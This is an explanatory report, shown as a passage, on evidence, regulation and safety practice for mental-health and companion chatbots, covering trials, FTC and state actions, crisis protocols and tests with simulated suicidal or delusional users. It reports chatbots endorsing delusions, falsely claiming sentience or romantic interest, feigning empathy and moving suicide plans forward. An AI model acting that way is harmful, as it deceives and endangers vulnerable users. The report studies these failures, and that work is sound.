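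The benefits persisted three months later, though about 35% of each group had dropped out by then and all the results were self-reported, as Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes. The researchers worked with Kai's maker, and the product has a human support team on call at all hours. The students were also not especially ill. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* describes what may be the same trial, with 977 Israeli students in the same three groups. That trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders, and the average starting depression score was 7.9, below the 10 at which doctors commonly assess patients further.

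Only one of these recent trials compared a therapy app with a general-purpose chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked 44 adults to complete nine sessions with the app ChatMind over three weeks, and 60 others to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 received no treatment. Both chatbots outperformed no treatment on one depression questionnaire by nearly half a standard deviation (0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire, or on anxiety or well-being. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 39% of its users finished their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's.

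The trial was sized to detect a very large effect, so it was too small to prove that the two work equally well. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. However, it undermines the assumption that an app designed for therapy must help more than ChatGPT.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports the same lack of benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a British trial of Wysa among 76 patients waiting for therapy. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it, but because 30 patients dropped out, the trial could not rule out a benefit.

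Reviews that pool many trials find modest effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten trials with 1,301 participants and finds that depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations. Eight trials show practically no effect on anxiety (0.03), although Kai did best on anxiety. An earlier review of 18 trials, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), found smaller benefits for both depression (0.26) and anxiety (0.19), and neither was substantial after three months. Such reviews often mix scripted chatbots with generative ones. The 2026 paper also cites an estimate that only 16% of mental health interventions using language models have been rigorously tested to see whether they work.

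This evidence would support a cautious claim that some chatbots modestly reduce depressive symptoms over several weeks, but it does not support calling chatbots in general "proven".

### How chatbots behave as counsellors

A patient's average score can improve even if some of the chatbot's replies are bad, so researchers also examine the conversations. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people with mental health conditions and asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama, showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. Larger and newer models did not reliably show less stigma.

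Moore and colleagues also tested how chatbots, including commercial therapy chatbots, replied to signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. Some replies went along with a delusion or missed a veiled reference to suicide. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that language models can reproduce stigma even when people find them supportive, which would make users' satisfaction poor evidence of good care.

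Iftikhar and colleagues compared chatbots' conduct with professional codes of ethics in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025). Seven trained peer counsellors held sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to use cognitive behavioural therapy, and three licensed psychologists reviewed simulated sessions. The study identified 15 kinds of ethical violation. The chatbots gave generic advice that ignored people's circumstances, agreed with harmful beliefs, and used phrases such as "I understand" to suggest a connection that did not exist. The study does not estimate how often such violations occur, and a counsellor playing a client may push a chatbot harder than a real client would.

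These models are now several generations old, and newer tests suggest uneven progress. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual, a fault Iftikhar and colleagues also found. In the Singaporean simulations of suicidal crises, 2026 models from different companies varied widely in how many harmful replies they gave. Old results therefore cannot prove that a current chatbot is unsafe, and a good result for one current model does not show that another is safe.

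### Why one product's trial cannot support another's claims

The example chatbot's provider might want to cite the Therabot trial, since both products are generative chatbots that use CBT. The FTC's guidance allows this only if the research is relevant to the specific product. In one of its examples, the maker of a probiotic drink cites good trials of a different strain in a time-released capsule. The maker has to consider whether the strain, the form and the participants are similar enough for the results to apply to the drink.

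For a chatbot, the equivalent of the strain is the language model together with its instructions, memory and safety filters. The earlier test of Limbic's software showed how much these additions can change a model's behavior. The equivalent of the capsule is how people receive the product, which for Therabot included daily prompts and staff who could step in. The therapist version of the example chatbot uses a different model, has no such staff and does not check whether its users have depression. A trial of the whole Therabot service cannot show what Therabot would have done without supervision.

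Vecchione and colleagues likewise argue that findings from purpose-built systems do not extend to general-purpose models. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy app. That result is direct evidence about ChatGPT, so it does not weaken the argument or justify applying results from ChatMind to general-purpose models. The trial covers three weeks of deliberate use by adults who were not in treatment, with a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

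Model updates make claims harder to support because a trial can take a year or more, and the provider may have changed the model twice by the time it ends. If each update required a new trial, nobody could truthfully advertise an up-to-date therapy chatbot. The FTC considers the cost and feasibility of research when deciding how much evidence a claim needs, but it still requires some. It seems reasonable for a provider to keep the tested version available, or to compare each new version with it on the same set of conversations and have clinicians score the results. If the new version does worse or behaves very differently, the old trial no longer supports the claim.

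### The "robot lawyer" and the FTC's inquiry

The FTC has acted against a company that gave its chatbot a professional title. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. Under an order that became final in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also needs evidence before it can claim that its service performs like a real lawyer. The company settled without admitting liability and said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers of services it had long since discontinued.

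DoNotPay settled, so no court decided whether it had deceived anyone. The FTC's reasoning would still apply to an "AI therapist", because the title suggests that the product performs like a human therapist. To support that, a provider would need to show that its chatbot does about as well as effective human therapy. Kai's trial is weak evidence for such a claim because the group therapy its human therapists provided did no better than a waiting list at reducing anxiety.

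In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement, and tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though it can open a case if the answers give it reason to. The following month, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and gave questions from regulators as one of its reasons.

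### The states' suits

State attorneys general have gone further and sued companies. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's consumer protection law. The suit alleges that the company put profit before children's safety and exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The company has responded to such criticism by pointing to its safety measures for minors, including its ban on open-ended chats.

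In mid-October 2026 eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents. The states further allege that OpenAI misled the public into believing that it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

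OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and consults outside experts. It says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. The averages do not rebut the allegations, which concern the minority who confide in ChatGPT or use it for hours. OpenAI's better argument may be that it introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026 and that the incidents in the suits may all predate it. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

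The allegation about safety testing fits consumer law best, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its records. The states also object that the chatbot pretends to be compassionate. That is harder to judge, because many people know a program has no feelings and still like it to be polite. If a court treated a warm manner as a deceptive practice, the general assistant in the example would be at risk even though its store listing never mentions emotions.

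Companies may settle such cases before a court rules on them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media and teenagers, and to new safety measures. A settlement that large could matter more to a provider than a fine under any of the chatbot statutes.

### Rewriting the example chatbot's claims

Suppose that the example chatbot's provider has tested whether the app works reliably but has run no trials. Its four descriptions then need these changes:

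| Version | Unsupported wording | Wording that matches the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | "answers to any question" | "Your AI assistant for everyday life. Get help with emails, trips and bills. It makes mistakes, so check anything important." |
| Companion | "always there for you"; "feel less alone" | "An AI companion to chat with. Talk about your day, swap stories and pick up where you left off." |
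| Stress coach | "sleep better" | "Your AI coach for everyday stress. Breathing exercises, wind-down routines and habit reminders in five minutes a day." |
| Therapist | "therapist"; "proven"; "relieve your symptoms" | "We are testing an AI program for depression. Adults with a diagnosis can ask to join the study." |

Someone with chest pain or an eviction notice could take the general assistant's old promise seriously, though it may sound like harmless exaggeration. In the companion's description, "pick up where you left off" is a claim about memory, which the provider can check, but only research with users can establish whether the companion helps them "feel less alone". The new wording also drops "share your secrets", which implies confidentiality that the provider may not be able to offer.

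The new description of the stress coach lists what the app contains rather than what it achieves, but still implies that the exercises help with stress. The provider should therefore ask an expert whether the published research used similar exercises in a similar way. If not, the provider needs its own study.

Rewording cannot make the therapist version ready for sale, because it also needs authorisation as a device. Its provider can honestly offer only a place in a properly approved trial. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect needs about 16 participants per group divided by the square of the effect size. For the pooled effect on depression of 0.40, that means 100 people per group, or around 150 if a third drop out. A comparison with another plausible treatment would probably show a smaller difference. Detecting an effect of 0.20 takes 400 people per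 group, or about 1,200 in total after allowing for the same dropout rate. A provider with a million weekly users should be able to recruit that many.

If the trial succeeded and the FDA authorised the product, the provider could advertise the result like this: "In a 12-week trial, adults with depression who used this program alongside their usual care improved by two points more on a 27-point scale than those who used a comparison app." The numbers are invented, but the sentence includes who took part, how long the trial lasted, and what the program was compared with. If clinicians monitored the conversations during the trial, the advertisement should mention that too, and the provider should keep paying them to do so after the launch.

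## Protecting users in crisis or with delusions

Researchers can exclude people in acute danger from a trial, but a provider cannot keep them out of a publicly available app. Some users of any widely used chatbot will be thinking of suicide. Others will have *delusions*, false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence, such as the belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The crisis protocols that several American states require deal mainly with suicide and self-harm. Delusions are harder to handle with a set procedure because the user may not want help and the chatbot can make the delusion worse just by agreeing.

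### A crisis protocol step by step

Suppose a user of the example chatbot writes on Monday that her family would be better off without her. On Thursday, in a new conversation, she asks how many of her sleeping pills she can safely take at once. A careful patient might ask the same question, so software that checks each message separately would probably let it pass. The protocol must first connect the two conversations.

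OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's internal tests, the updates improved the rate of safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

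The next step is to judge how serious the danger is. Clinicians distinguish *ideation*, thinking about suicide, from *planning*, having a method or a time in mind. Liao and colleagues use a scale with five levels: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. Monday's message suggests suicidal thoughts, and Thursday's may be planning. The chatbot can find out more by asking her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself and whether she has a plan. Research has not supported the common fear that asking plants the idea.

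The chatbot then has to respond without giving her information she could use to harm herself. It should explain why it is worried, listen without judging, and ask about the people and reasons that have kept her safe so far. It should also refer her to help she can reach, such as the 988 line in the United States, or to the emergency number if she is in immediate danger. A referral shouldn't end the conversation, because she may need encouragement to make the call.

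OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name another adult to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in, without details of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, which is fast for a company of its size but could be too slow for someone about to overdose.

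Finally, the provider should record what the software detected, how it rated the danger, what the chatbot replied, what the reviewers decided and how long everything took. The record should also include anything the contact or the user later reports about what happened. California requires a yearly count of referrals, but the provider could not use that count to tell whether the protocol works.

It is hard to contradict a delusion without driving the person away, and a chatbot may have to do it in hundreds of messages over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that aircraft are targeting him and inserting thoughts into his mind. In the sample reply, ChatGPT takes his fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional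 or a friend.

### How many users show signs of danger

The best-known figures come from the same announcement, in which OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of *psychosis* (losing touch with reality) or *mania* (abnormally high energy and mood). The two groups overlap. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. If the rates still hold, about 1.5 million of ChatGPT's billion weekly users are in the first group and 700,000 are in the second. For the example chatbot, the figures would be 1,500 and 700.

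OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs, having outside clinicians review them, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matching conversations. The estimates therefore describe what people typed and are not diagnoses. They leave out people who hid their intentions and may include a novelist who described a character's plans in the first person. OpenAI warns that the figures could change substantially as its definitions and methods improve. They are also more than a year old, although NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used them in September 2026 to estimate that over a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

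### Why most alerts would be wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that the example chatbot has a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and that 0.15% of its million weekly users are at risk:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
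|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not at risk, but they outnumber those at risk by 666 to 1. For half the alerts to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86%.

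OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. Its estimate of 0.15% must come from a more precise method than this detector, which would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were at risk. The announcement does not give the method's sensitivity or specificity.

False alerts also accumulate. If they occurred at random each week, a user who was never at risk would have a 41% chance of at least one within a year. In practice, people such as crime writers, nurses and teenagers who joke about dying would trigger them repeatedly.

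A provider's response to an alert should depend on how much harm a false one would do. If the chatbot shows a hotline number to people who don't need it, they lose a few seconds. If it wrongly alerts a parent, the family has a frightening evening, and the teenager may never confide in the chatbot again. Parents may also stop taking alerts seriously after several false ones. Even a correct alert can do harm if the parent is causing the distress.

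Reviewers can remove many of the false alerts. If they confirm 90% of the correct alerts and dismiss 95% of the false ones, about 1,215 correct and 500 false alerts would remain, so 71% would be correct. But they would also dismiss alerts about 135 people who are in danger, in addition to the 150 whom the detector missed. At ten minutes per alert, the work would occupy about 47 full-time staff. Reviewers may do worse, since they work from the same text the software analyzes and cannot hear the user's voice.

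Even after such a review, a provider that called the emergency services for every alert would send them to about 500 people a week who did not need them. In the United States the police often answer these calls, and their arrival can be dangerous for someone who is psychotic. In 2025, police in Florida shot dead a man whose delusions involved ChatGPT, after his father called them. ChatGPT's warning system can alert parents "or, if necessary, emergency services", according to The Decoder, but no figures appear to exist on how such calls turn out. It seems sensible to reserve emergency calls for users who have described a plan, have the means and intend to act soon.

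The provider would also struggle to find out how many people its detector misses. Only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is at risk, so clinicians who read the conversations of 10,000 of them would expect to find one or two missed cases. A provider that publishes a sensitivity of 90% has therefore probably measured it on test conversations, which may be more explicit than real ones.

### Tests with simulated suicidal users

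Liao and colleagues published the most detailed recent comparison in October 2026. They wrote six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, and made two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. Between May and July 2026, a language model played these characters in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of the apps. The researchers ran 120 conversations with each product, counting the three Character.AI personas as separate products. GPT-5.4 then checked the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a suicide plan, and seven kinds of protective behaviour.

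| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps often became more harmful as the risk of suicide grew. Replika averaged 6.0 harmful instances per conversation with someone who had suicidal thoughts and 18.0 with someone who had a plan. The "Best Friend" average rose from 10.6 to 21.2. In 71% of the 240 companion-app conversations with someone who had a plan, at least one reply glorified suicide, moved the plan forward or gave harmful instructions. GPT-5.5 became safer when the person had a plan, and the share of its conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

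Chatbots that detected the danger did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but most of its conversations were still harmful, a failure that a provider would miss if it tested only for detection. At the stage of suicidal thoughts, the companion apps did a fair amount of sympathetic listening but referred users to crisis help in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose models.

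The scoring has weaknesses. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours but did not check GPT-5.4's scores for the conversations. They also disagreed about the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most between the two stages. GPT-5.4's scores may be biased towards other OpenAI models, though Anthropic's model scored best. These problems could change the numbers but are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 85%.

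Most distressed conversations never reach a crisis. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies these conversations using about 47,000 turns of real dialogue. The turns came from transcripts donated by Character.AI and Replika users, and from another 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Software sorted each user's message by type of vulnerability and each reply by type of response. The researchers then estimated how likely each response was in each situation using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what a system seems to favour from its behaviour.

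When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice or practical support than Replika (by 30 percentage points) or Character.AI (by 25). Replika mostly asked questions and offered warmth. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. A chatbot that stops asking questions gets less information about whether the person is in danger, and some people will feel dismissed by the referral. A protocol that only counts referrals would miss both problems and record the change as an improvement.

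The comparison between products is rough because the transcripts came from different studies and the donors chose what to share. Chu and colleagues also found exploratory signs that GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people who were more depressed, anxious and lonely. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and they gave it only minimal instructions, so the four-week trend mainly supports running longer tests on current products.

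### Tests with delusional users

In a *delusional spiral*, a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's agreement strengthen each other over a long conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. They might have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer might have prompted them.

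*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 of these users. Each model wrote a reply to every user message in the excerpts. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the replies showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring love or discouraging self-harm.

When the researchers tested both models on the same conversations, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, 50% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 16% of the time, which is a large fall. The chatbots' original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, showed such behaviour 86% of the time, but comparing GPT-5.4 with them overstates the progress because the researchers had picked these conversations for their harmful replies.

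Other companies' models did not all improve in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviour in 64% of replies, and a version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had one of the lowest rates at about 13%. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the replies where this was relevant, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. A model can avoid reinforcing a delusion and still fail to protect the person who has it. In one case, a larger Qwen model reasoned that it could not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story through the user's love.

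Chatbots did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the test material, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after accounting for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the conversation. A 20-message test will therefore tend to understate these problems in a companion chatbot, whose users may write thousands of messages.

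Eighteen users is a small sample, and the judging model agreed only moderately with human raters. Moore and colleagues also tested the bare models, without the memory and extra safety software of the finished apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference affects results. It compared ChatGPT's public app with the programming interface that researchers usually use to test models, running 56 conversations with a simulated user who was manic, psychotic or drawn to conspiracy theories. Two people graded every reply. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the interface as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the interface. When the team repeated its test of one interface two months later, the behaviour had reversed completely, although the model's name had not changed.

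A provider should therefore regularly run long test conversations in the app that its customers use. For the example chatbot, this means testing all four versions separately, because their instructions differ.

### What the providers do

OpenAI has published more about its safeguards than the other companies, so outsiders have been able to check more of them. It trains its models to refuse instructions for suicide, shows local helplines and sends sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so the desired response is partly a matter of opinion.

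Trusted Contact is a sensible design, but few people may have it switched on. An NPR producer who opened a new account received no information about the feature, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first responded that it had no such feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said people with suicidal thoughts had told her they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may therefore be the least willing to name a contact.

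The main safeguard for teenagers is ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions OpenAI introduced in August 2026. ChatGPT applies it to anyone who gives an age under 18. It also estimates age from the account's age, when the person is active, what they talk about and other patterns of use. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about self-harm and, since August, eating disorders, but cannot read the chats. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish version of its parental controls page, adds that since July OpenAI has also alerted parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity. OpenAI designed these alerts to exclude fiction, gaming and general anger, which should reduce false alarms.

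Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found serious gaps. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it necessary. Age estimation never moved the test accounts registered to adults into the teenage version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. ChatGPT did consistently refuse explicit sexual role play.

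Tests of ChatGPT's teen safety features triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). These totals don't give a detection rate, because one alert can cover many prompts and some prompts may not have warranted an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, but none produced a timely alert.

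OpenAI could avoid false alarms by waiting for a pattern over several weeks before alerting parents, though it has not said that it does this. Parents would then get no alert about a child who is in danger on the first evening. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send one when it should, and how many families have linked accounts. Without these numbers, parents cannot know whether the absence of an alert means that their child is safe.

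Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults. In December 2025 it said that it closes accounts once it confirms that the user is a minor, and described a classifier that checks for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner with helplines. The best independent evidence is Claude Sonnet 5's low rate of harm in the Singaporean test, though 47% of its conversations there contained at least one harmful instance.

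When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it said it would estimate users' ages with its own model and outside age-checking services. It has also shown a notice with a suicide hotline when users type certain phrases. Replika is for adults only and has offered a help button that leads to crisis resources, but users must choose to press it. Neither company appears to have published figures on how many users are in crisis or how often its safeguards work. The Singaporean test suggests that these safeguards seldom led to a referral in mid-2026.

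### Whether the description should raise the standard

A human therapist whose patient mentions suicide has to do more than a friend. The therapist asks about plans and means, writes a safety plan with the patient, arranges to speak again soon and may break confidentiality if the danger is serious. People expect a friend to take the matter seriously and get help, and they expect a stranger at least not to make it worse. A provider that describes its chatbot as a therapist or a friend invites people to rely on it as they would on a human in that role.

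In the Character.AI results, the "Therapist" persona was the same model as "Best Friend" and "Bully Cheerleader" under a different label. It was no safer than either, though users might choose it because it sounds safer. Its rate of 92.5% was higher than the 85.0% for "Best Friend", but with 120 conversations each, the difference could be due to chance.

The description also affects who signs up. The figure of 0.15% comes from a general assistant, and nobody has published comparable rates for the other kinds of chatbot. The next table assumes higher rates for the other versions of the example chatbot, with the same detector as before:

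| Version | Assumed share at risk | Correct alerts | False alerts | Users at risk missed | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Stress coach | 0.3% | 2,700 | 9,970 | 300 | 21% |
| Companion | 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 500 | 31% |
| Therapist | 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 2,000 | 65% |

If these rates are roughly right, the therapist version's provider has a much better reason than the general assistant's provider to involve a person after an alert, because most of its alerts are correct. It would need more than twice as many reviewers. It would also miss 2,000 people a week, so it could not rely on detection alone. Like a clinic, it should ask every user about suicidal thoughts at the start and at regular intervals.

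A good argument against making the standard depend on how a chatbot is described is that far more people in crisis talk to ChatGPT than to any therapy chatbot, so a lenient rule for general assistants would leave most of them with weaker protection. The general assistants GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than the companion apps, which suggests that such assistants can meet a high standard.

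The most defensible approach is to set a demanding minimum for every chatbot and add duties for those that invite more reliance. All four versions of the example chatbot should track signs of danger across conversations, refuse harmful instructions, contradict delusions and refer people to help. The companion should also drop its persona in a crisis and let users name a trusted contact when they sign up. The therapist should have clinicians on call who can speak to a user within minutes and check on them the next day. If the provider of the general assistant learns from its own records that many people use it as a therapist, it should take on some of these extra duties, however it describes the product in the app store.

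## Limiting dependence and acting in the user's interest

A crisis protocol does little for most people who talk to a chatbot every evening, because they are never in danger. They may still come to depend on the chatbot, see less of their friends, or grieve when the company replaces it. A provider that advertises "an AI friend who is always there for you" invites this attachment and profits from it. How much it owes its users in return depends partly on whether the attachment harms them.

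### Dependence and well-being

The best-known experiment comes from MIT and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use, and *emotional dependence*, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it.

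Loneliness and contact with other people both fell very slightly over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. Use was also fairly light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, about a third of the 80 minutes that Character.AI's chief executive has given as his users' average.

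The researchers did assign conversation topics at random, and the effects were mixed. People assigned personal topics, the kind companion chatbots encourage, ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose any topic. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. The provider of a general assistant therefore can't assume that people who mostly ask about impersonal subjects, such as history, won't become dependent on it.

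Surveys suggest that people's reasons for using a chatbot matter too. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Heavier users reported higher well-being overall, but users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or confided a lot. People with fewer friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship, so isolation may explain both the use and the low well-being. While 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason, 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

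In the later *Living with AI Companions*, much the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for their original reason for using them. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

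The effect along this path was tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would score about 0.02 of a standard deviation lower on well-being. The researchers also measured all three things in the same second survey, so an unhappy person might have withdrawn from friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

A small average effect can hide serious problems among a minority of users. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The teenagers described lost sleep, falling grades, and relapses after trying to quit. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so we can't tell from them how common these problems are. Some teenagers cut down when they recognised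 the harm or when life offline improved. Others left because new restrictions on the platform annoyed them.

This evidence gives a provider good reason to look for the few people whose use is crowding out sleep, school and friends, though it doesn't justify treating every regular user as a victim.

### Replies to a goodbye

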